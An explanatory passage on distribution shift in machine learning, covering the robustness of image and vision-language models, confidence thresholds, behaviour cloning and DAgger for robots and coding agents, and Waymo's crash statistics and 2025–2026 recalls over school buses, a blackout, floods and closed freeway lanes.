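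The CLIP paper acknowledges that the model did not solve the underlying problem. CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels. Its training data contained almost no images resembling those digits. The paper says CLIP only tries to make all data "effectively in-distribution", and calls it naive to assume this will work.

Newer models still have weak spots of this kind. Perception Encoder identified only 41.1% of pictures in a collection of 2,101 plant and animal classes and 62.3% in a collection of household pictures from under-represented populations, though it did better on both than the models it was compared with. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision–language models, lists medical images, charts, documents and unusual lighting among the settings where accuracy may drop sharply. *OODBench* (Lin,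 Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 40,000 examples chosen to differ from typical training data, and accuracy fell notably even for common categories.

Artificial damage to pictures, such as blur and noise, also still lowers models' accuracy. In Ramachandran and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 62.5%, and a large CLIP-type model's fell from 84.4% to 67.0%. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP's advantage over ordinary models was largely limited to naturally occurring shifts.

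Odd combinations of familiar things cause some of the largest drops in performance. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) started with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and had a language model add something to the scene. An image generator drew several versions, and an object detector discarded those in which it could not find the dragonfly. They kept the version on which a weaker model did worst, then repeated the process. After three rounds, the dragonfly was perched on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets.

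Accuracy fell by about 45% for image classifiers and about 23% for vision–language models answering questions about pictures. With one image generator, four classifiers averaged 77% accuracy after one addition to the pictures, 49.5% after two and 24% after three. Generated pictures without additions lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, so the use of generated pictures did not cause the drop. Different models failed on the same additions. Adding a hot-air balloon, for example, lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

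These figures overstate how often models would fail in ordinary use, because the program searched for pictures that cause mistakes. Some of the pictures were also faulty. When people checked a sample, they could not find the object in about 16% of the pictures the detector had accepted. As with ImageNet-Hard, a search for difficult pictures would tend to collect the faulty ones.

More varied training data alone cannot handle two kinds of shift. Someone has to estimate the new frequency of pneumonia if it becomes more common, and supply the new definition or relabel the old cases if a hospital changes how it defines the disease. Pooling data from several hospitals might weaken a shortcut based on one hospital's equipment. Zech and colleagues' combined network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the single-hospital networks' 0.725 and 0.756, though 39 cases are too few to be sure. But their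 experiment with the five groups shows that pooling can also create a shortcut if the disease is more common at one hospital than another.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A program that can't classify an unfamiliar input correctly could still be safe to use if it declined to answer. The simplest way to do this is to set a confidence threshold. The program accepts the model's most probable class if its probability is at least, say, 0.8, and otherwise passes the case to a person. Raising the threshold usually lets fewer mistakes through but sends more correct answers for checking.

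Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give a small example of how a confidence threshold can fail when inputs change. A model classifies two pictures correctly, with 90% and 60% confidence, and a threshold of 80% accepts only the first answer. After the pictures are altered, the model gives one right answer at 60% and one wrong answer at 80%. The threshold again accepts one answer, but it is the wrong one.

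A model can be confident and wrong partly because softmax scores each class relative to the others, so a badger gets 94% for "coyote" merely by looking less like the alternatives. Training also contributes, because the loss covers only the training examples and doesn't determine the output for other kinds of input. If the model has learned a shortcut, the misleading clue can be just as clear in a new image as it was in training. A metal token in the corner of an X-ray may lead the network to predict pneumonia with high confidence even if the lungs are healthy.

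A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers can check this on data similar to the training data, but the model may not stay well calibrated when the data changes. Zech and colleagues found that a network trained on data from either NIH or Mount Sinai was poorly calibrated on data from the other.

Low confidence is still a useful warning. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures rephotographed from a screen or a paper print, and counted a failure when a model classified the original correctly but the new photograph wrongly. Under mild conditions, the 20% of pictures with the lowest original confidence included 58% of the failures for screens and 36% for prints, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random. The other failures, including most of those for prints, were on pictures the model had originally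 classified with more confidence.

A better method was to add artificial damage to each picture and average the probability that the model then gave to the correct class. It found 67% and 45% of the failures. Because this method needs the correct label, a builder can use it to choose which pictures to test, but not to determine when a program in use should decline to answer.

Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs produces many false alarms if such inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of these but also 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones. A person then has to check more than 50 flagged inputs, on average, to find each unfamiliar one.

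Vision–language models answer in words, so they are no longer limited to a fixed list of classes. When told to choose from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such models sometimes gave a name not on the list. Earlier studies counted every such answer as wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* instead matched each one to the nearest class on the list, and about 39% of the unlisted answers from one model, Qwen3-VL, were then correct.

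These models can also decline to answer, but they may not do so unprompted. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) sets out a test with 150 questions that can be answered from the picture and 150 that can't, with no hint that declining is allowed. The answerable half is necessary because a model that always declined would otherwise get a perfect score.

A comparison of CLIP with people shows how useful it can be to recognise uncertainty. Five people matched 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs to 37 breeds and could answer "I don't know". They got 54% right with no examples and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. Almost all of the improvement was on pictures they had been unsure about. CLIP scored 93.5% without examples, but it had to name a breed every time.

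One practical way to handle new species in camera-trap images is to use a model that detects animals without identifying their species. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) describes a detector of this kind that could find animals of species absent from its training data. Biologists moving to a new region can use it to find the animals, then label a smaller set of local pictures to train a classifier for the species that live there.

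## Learning to act from human demonstrations

A program that steers a car or moves a robot arm can cause a distribution shift through its own actions. If a driving program steers slightly too far to the left, it gets a different view of the road and has to choose its next action from there. By contrast, mislabelling one photograph doesn't change which photograph a classifier receives next.

### Behaviour cloning

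The simplest way to train such a program is behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task while a computer records each situation and the expert's action. The situation is the input and the action is its label, so ordinary supervised learning can use the recording to fit a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a computer this way to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The input was the game's picture shrunk to 25 × 19 pixels, and the label was the position of a human player's joystick, between −1 and 1. The loss was the squared difference, as for the cat classifier.

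Labels of this kind take little effort to collect, because the player produces about 1,000 in one lap just by driving. Demonstrations also capture skills that are hard to write down as rules. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The method also works for text. The answers that contractors wrote for InstructGPT were demonstrations, and training a model to reproduce them was behaviour cloning.

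Some mistakes are unavoidable. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists causes such as noisy sensors, delays, networks that are too small, and experts who hesitate or overshoot. A good player keeps the kart away from the edge of the track, so the recording contains few pictures taken there and few examples of steering back. If a small error brings the kart to the edge, the policy must act in a situation for which it has few or no labels. This makes another mistake more likely, which may take the kart even further from the situations in the recording.

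### How mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much harm this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the policy's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, measured on situations from the expert's own runs. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be εT. Ross and Bagnell showed that when they do, the expected number can be on the order of εT².

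Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the square with a short calculation. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it is lost from then on, it gets that step and all later ones wrong, T − t + 1 in total. The expected number of mistakes is then

ε × T + ε(1 − ε) × (T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1) × 1

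which is less than T²ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the results are:

| Steps, T | Mistakes without compounding | If lost after the first mistake | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

In the 100-step task, about 90% of runs contain no mistakes, while the rest go wrong for about half their length on average. A policy that is 99.9% accurate on the expert's recordings can therefore fail in one run out of ten.

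Longer tasks need much lower error rates. To keep the bound at 10 when the task grows from 100 steps to 1,000, the builder has to cut ε to a hundredth of its previous value. On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.25, that takes 100 million times as much data.

More data from the expert may not help. In the kart experiment, the track floated in space and the kart could fall off anywhere. Ross and colleagues found that the cloned policy fell off as often after many recorded laps as after a few, because the laps were all much alike. They saw the same problem in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right up against an obstacle, because the expert's demonstrations included no jumps from that position.

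### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects labels for the situations that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the builder trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the computer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action the expert would have taken.
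4. The builder adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The builder repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the kart drifts to the edge in step 2, the expert's labels in step 3 show how to steer back. Each round used one lap of about 1,000 labels. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger's policies travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 or so, and again outperformed cloning.

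Whether the cost grows in proportion to T depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost compared with the expert is then at most

u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate on the situations the policy itself reaches. If the expert can always put things right within about three steps, u is about 3, and a 100-step task with ε = 0.001 has an extra cost of at most 0.3. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the bound is 10 again. The policy may also find it harder to reach a low ε, because it has to fit a wider range of situations than the expert's recordings contain. In theory the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to u × T, although 20 rounds were enough for the games.

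Those 20 rounds required about 20,000 labels from the human player, or a little over an hour of labelling at the game's rate of five steering decisions a second. The player also has to come back after each retraining and say how to steer a kart that doesn't respond to their input.

Robot researchers often use a version in which a person takes control instead. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), a paper on robot hands, an operator watches the robot and, when they judge that it is about to fail, picks a moment from the last five seconds to return to. The operator matches the robot's pose, takes over and finishes the task. The researchers add the correction to the data and retrain. This needs fewer labels, but somebody has to watch the robot the whole time.

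### When recordings alone are enough

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case no method, including DAgger, can beat cloning, even if it may query the expert in every situation it reaches. After any number of runs, the learner may never have entered some situations, so they remain unlabelled. In a task where a wrong action in those situations can't be undone, the loss grows with T² under any method. Rajaraman and colleagues also noted that, given a single demonstration, cloning makes no mistakes on the example Ross and Bagnell had used to show that errors compound. The example shows what a policy with error rate ε could do, but doesn't establish whether cloning would produce one.

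Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the length of the task. The earlier argument about mushrooms and a finite list of rules shows how this is possible. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the expert's policy is on a list of 3.5 billion candidates. Each complete demonstration counts as one example, and a policy is bad if it would depart from the expert at any point in more than 1% of runs. About 2,500 demonstrations are then enough to rule out every bad policy with 95% probability, whether a run has 100 steps or 1,000. The learner faces the same situations as the expert would until it first departs from what the expert would do, so the 1% limit also holds when the learner is in control.

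This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step, ε, as given. A longer demonstration contains more labels, and a policy that agrees with all of them has a lower ε.

The result depends on several conditions. The learner must use the same policy at every step, since a separate rule for each step would make the list of candidate policies far longer. That list must include the expert's policy. A failed run must also carry a fixed penalty, however long it is. If every step adds to the penalty, the loss grows in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using a training loss that falls as the policy gives the expert's action a higher probability. They found that the cloned policies did no worse on longer tasks.

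Human experts often break these conditions, for example by making random slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that a learner trying to match the expert without the slips may need a number of recordings that grows exponentially with T. The growth factor is roughly the reciprocal of the chance that a recording contains no slip. If 5% of the expert's actions are random, it is about 190 for 100 steps and about 2 × 10²² for 1,000. If the learner can instead ask the same unreliable expert what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches, the number grows only with T².

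Experts may also know things the learner does not. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians. DAgger helped mainly when the expert program knew in advance which patients would arrive. When the expert faced the same uncertainty as the learner, one round of cloning already worked well.

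A demonstrator's memory is another kind of hidden knowledge. Many robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, so a policy that copies a person's pause can't tell how long it has been pausing. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, using a simulated robot that screws a leg into a table top. Such robots usually carry out several planned actions before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that control errors can grow as fast as 2^T over T steps, and that executing several planned actions at a time reduces this growth. Zeng and colleagues found clear signs of compounding errors with only 100 demonstrations, but with 200 or more, the demonstrator's hidden memory mattered more. Three rounds of DAgger with 40 corrections each fixed errors such as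 missed insertions, but did not stop the robot from repeatedly lining up the leg, since the corrections depended on the same hidden memory.

### Coding agents with a larger model as the expert

Language-model agents, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, face the same problem as the kart. An agent that edits the wrong file early on ends up in a situation that no successful demonstration contains. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used DAgger to train two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to fix bugs in real software. The expert was a language model with 30 billion parameters.

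On each of 2,338 training tasks, the student and the teacher took turns at random, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher labelled every turn with the action it would have taken, even when the student acted. Li and colleagues then tested the students on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software faults whose fixes a program can check.

| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
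|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student performs the whole task and the teacher scores each token the student writes. A weak student goes wrong early, so much of the scoring covers attempts that can no longer succeed. The reinforcement learning figures are a poor comparison because that training used only 293 tasks.

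DAgger's lead over distillation for the smaller student is 18 tasks out of 466, which could be luck, though the methods ranked in the same order for both students. Li and colleagues' measurement of drift is more direct evidence. They compared the smaller student's word probabilities with the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With cloning, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

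A teacher model makes it practical to label every step of thousands of attempts, which would be very expensive with human programmers. But the student still learns by copying the teacher, so somebody first has to build a model that can do the task.

### Corrections for robots

People usually still provide the labels for robots, but a few corrections can make a large difference. *FlowDAgger* (2026) tested eight tasks on real robots, using between 5 and 20 corrected attempts per task. Average success rose from 48% to 77%, compared with 65% for ordinary fine-tuning. Ten corrected attempts raised success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%, while twenty raised success at inserting a plug only from 60% to 72%. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so chance could explain the smaller gains. Longer tasks can take more work. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) collected 120 corrected attempts per task over two rounds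 for folding a box and hanging up a jacket.

Extra corrections can also fail to help. In *DexHiL* (2026), adding corrections with plain DAgger raised a robot hand's success rate at pulling out a tissue from 75% to 80%, but lowered its success rate at grasping a plush toy from 35% to 20%. Giving the corrections more weight in training raised these rates to 95% and 65%. A more basic difficulty, raised in *OopsieRecover* (2026), is that a correction normally helps only in situations similar to the one where the person made it. The paper's method has a vision–language model propose why the person stepped in, so that the robot can apply the correction elsewhere. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots got 61.0% of the way through their tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

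Robots can need less human help as training continues. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent monitor four robot workstations and call an operator only when a robot could not recover by itself, so one person could supervise several stations. Rounds of DAgger raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, the share of attempts needing human help fell from 87.5% in the first round to zero in the fourth.

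Larger fleets would need more operators if every improvement required new human corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that began with human demonstrations and DAgger, then learned from their own successful attempts. When a robot failed, a program searched the successful attempts for similar moments and gave those moments more weight in training. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on robots that had not supplied training data. People no longer had to show the robots what to do, but they still reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

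## Driverless cars and unforeseen road situations

Driving is a harder test of how a program handles unfamiliar situations than sorting photographs. A fleet that covers hundreds of millions of miles meets many rare events, each car has only seconds to respond, and a mistake can kill someone. The car's actions also affect what it meets next, so errors can compound as they did for the cloned kart driver. American companies must report crashes and safety defects to the government, so outsiders can see in unusual detail what goes wrong.

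Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo operated in 15 American cities in November 2026 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

### Learned models, rules, maps and human help

A Waymo car relies on more than supervised learning. Trained networks recognise objects in data from cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Other software predicts what nearby road users will do and chooses how to drive. Engineers add rules, such as treating a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Maps and weather limits determine where and when the cars may operate. Engineers also test the software in simulation.

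Waymo says its driving software can also use remote assistance, contacting a human agent for more information in difficult or uncommon situations. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a team of these agents responds to the software's requests. As with a confidence threshold, the software won't request help if it misreads a situation with high confidence.

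A driverless car relies on many parts, so a failure on the road may have causes other than supervised learning. If a car drives into a closed lane, a network may have failed to recognise the cones. It may also have recognised them, but another part of the software gave more weight to avoiding a slow lorry. Or the map may have been out of date. More labelled pictures of cones would help only if recognition was the problem.

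### How many miles would show that a car is safe

One way to test whether the whole combination works is to drive it and count the deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles this would take. It started from the American death rate, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This rate, F, is 0.0000000109 deaths per mile.

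Suppose a driverless car is exactly as dangerous as the average human driver. The chance that it completes n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To rule out with 95% confidence that the car is this dangerous or worse, the test has to be long enough for that chance to fall to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. In 2016, the most experienced developer's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

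The figure also holds only if nobody dies during the test. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show that driverless cars are 20% better than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths on average and the better fleet about 44, a difference only just large enough to rule out chance. The paper objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes another method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes.

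Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before the cars go on sale. Critics have mostly accepted the arithmetic but questioned its inputs. The website Driverless Future points out that RAND counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead lowers the rate for human drivers by about 8%, which would raise the required test distance to about 300 million miles.

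A more basic objection, in a safety researcher's mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, is that nobody puts a car on the road without first taking many precautions, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence people already had. Good earlier evidence would reduce the miles needed, but the number then depends on how far one trusts that evidence.

The calculation is also valid only if the car and the roads stay the same, much as supervised learning relies on a fixed data distribution. A software update can change how a car behaves, and driving in a new city changes what it encounters. Safe miles driven with the old software are therefore weaker evidence about the safety of the new software.

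### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison with human drivers on fatal crashes in the areas where it drives, and it doesn't report those crashes separately.

Less severe crashes are more common, so a comparison needs fewer miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Compared with that rate, a fleet would pass the 95% test after about 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo's fleet has driven 19 times as far, and its rate of these crashes differs greatly from the human rate.

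| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes comes from the first row. Its cars were involved in only three such crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

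Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, adjusted to match the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything biases that comparison against its cars.

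The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo conducts and publishes it, although it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and released the underlying data. The human drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or driving older cars. The figures aren't adjusted for the time of day, and the taxis sometimes travel empty, so there is nobody inside who could be hurt.

Some other evidence makes it unlikely that these differences explain the gap. Crashes that set off an airbag, which don't depend on whether the taxi has passengers, fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared 25 million driverless miles with people driving recent car models. Injury claims were 90% lower for the driverless cars, and property damage claims were 86% lower.

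A more serious limitation for judging unusual situations is that the comparison covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways to include them. A crash rate also leaves out dangerous mistakes that happen to hurt nobody, such as almost all of the incidents below. The cars can be much safer than people on average and still do things that few human drivers would do.

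### Stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. A recall is a company's formal admission of a safety defect, which Waymo can often fix with a software update.

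Waymo's driving software had long included a feature to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released a version with a new way of predicting other road users' intentions. This version sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on to clear the path.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November it updated its whole fleet so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over not blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. It filed the recall in December.

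The update doesn't seem to have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 of the cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

School buses are common, and the software had recognised them and stopped. The problem was a conflict between two sensible rules, which a change in a third part of the system exposed. Interactions like this are hard to test for because their number grows much faster than the number of features. A program with 100 features has 4,950 possible pairs and many more groups of three. An update introduced this defect after more than a year of driverless service without it, so it is also risky to pool miles from different software versions.

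### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo taxis stood at intersections with their hazard lights on, blocking streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

The cars could recognise a dark traffic light and had a rule for it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced this precaution when its fleet was smaller, and the blackout produced so many requests at once that the answers came late.

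Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and an agent takes a minute to answer each request. Twenty agents can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so they can keep up. If a blackout makes every car request help six times an hour, 6,000 requests arrive and the queue grows by 4,800 every hour. Twenty agents are therefore enough only if the cars run into trouble independently of one another. The same-distribution assumption similarly requires cases to be independent, and a power cut, a storm or an earthquake violates that requirement.

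Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested other possible causes before Waymo gave its explanation. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, or the software might have rejected everything the agents proposed. He also noted that some taxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered could matter as much as how many agents there were. A system that treats each car separately may help a car that still can't move because another is blocking it.

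Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross dark intersections with less delay, and promised to improve its emergency procedures. This should reduce the number of queries the cars send in the next blackout, but it helps less in an emergency that nobody has planned for. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said an earthquake would have been a problem.

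### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and carried on. The software recognised the danger but responded wrongly, so more labelled pictures of floods would not by themselves have made it stop.

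Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, but it is dangerous in deep water, where a driver can lose control of the car. Puddles and deep water may look alike from above, so the right choice depends on the estimated depth and on how much worse it is to mistake deep water for a puddle than the reverse. The fire alarm in an expensive house required the same kind of comparison. Waymo's filing doesn't explain how the software made its choice.

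The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving where and when flooding was more likely on faster roads. It decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles, and said it was still developing a final remedy. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing that remedy.

These restrictions avoid the situation without teaching the car to handle it, and they work only if the company knows where the water will be. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but at least two cars still got stuck, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. The company then paused all service in the area.

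### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Over the following year, its cars drove into closed lanes or roadworks at least 24 times. The first two groups below were in Phoenix and the third was in the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
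| 11 April | 1 | Reviewed it on 20 April, with the next five |
| 19 April | 5 | Restricted freeway driving, then changed its operations |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway rides in every city |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first 13 entries and describes two different mistakes. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

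The June update addressed both mistakes. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and allowed remote agents to do more if a car entered a construction zone. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

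Eight more entries followed between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated the software again to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) attributes these dates to the recall documents, but *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, which would put it before the update.

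None of the 24 entries led to a reported collision or injury. But the closures exist to protect people working on the road, and one car at freeway speed could kill several of them. This is Levesque's problem with averages, where a long run of harmless results is weak evidence about a rare and very harmful one. The counts also don't show whether the June update reduced the rate of mistakes, because Waymo hasn't published how many miles its cars drove past roadworks before and after it.

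Fifteen of the 24 entries occurred on just three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers vary more. But one successful update corrects every car in the fleet.

In June, before the later entries, Koopman criticised Waymo's response in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He argued that with school buses, floods and construction zones alike, Waymo had applied a quick fix, kept driving and then had further incidents. He thought it unrealistic to expect a company to track every road hazard in real time. The events of November support him on all three problems, although the storm suggests that a restriction can still limit how many cars get into trouble.

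Koopman also asked whether the fixes were difficult because Waymo had switched to end-to-end machine learning, in which one large network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Engineers cannot correct such a network by editing a single rule. If this is the reason, part of the difficulty comes from learning by example, but the recall filings don't contain the answer.

### The recalls of 19 November 2026

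California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited the cars' repeated entries into roadworks and an incident on Highway 280 in which a Waymo car tried to pass officers who were slowing the traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

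On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy.

The second recall concerned intersections where a person directs the traffic. One car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry will normally assume that the last instruction still applies. The car's software may have reacted as if the officer were no longer there, though Waymo's public statement doesn't include that detail. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

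The incident on Highway 280 involved a traffic break, a manoeuvre that many drivers have never seen. A police car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold the traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first one, soon after he moved to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because he could guess what the officer wanted. He thinks driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that software will have to learn its unwritten conventions case by case.

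His example fairly illustrates what people can do without training for a specific case, and Yann LeCun bases a wider argument on how quickly people learn to drive. But the example doesn't measure how reliably people do this. Some human drivers also pass police cars, enter closed lanes and drive into floods, and nobody has published figures on how often people and Waymo's cars make these mistakes in the same situations.

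### Which failures more training examples could fix

The incidents have different causes, and labelled examples would help with only some of them.

| Case | What went wrong | Would more labelled examples help? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | The cars did not recognise the signs | Probably |
| Cones in the Bay Area | Recognition, priorities or both | In part |
| School buses | A prediction set off the wrong rule | Perhaps, if they improved the prediction |
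| Flooded road | The car saw the water but did not stop | Only if the labels showed what to do |
| Hidden traffic officer | The car probably did not act on an earlier instruction | Only if the examples covered a period of time |
| Blackout | Too few human answers for the number of requests | Only by reducing the need to ask |

Most of these situations were foreseeable. Smith calls the conditions in the blackout unusual but foreseeable, and anyone listing what a taxi might encounter would soon mention floods, roadworks and police officers too. The engineers had not anticipated, or had not handled well enough, details such as how a rule about blocking buses would affect a car that was waiting for one.

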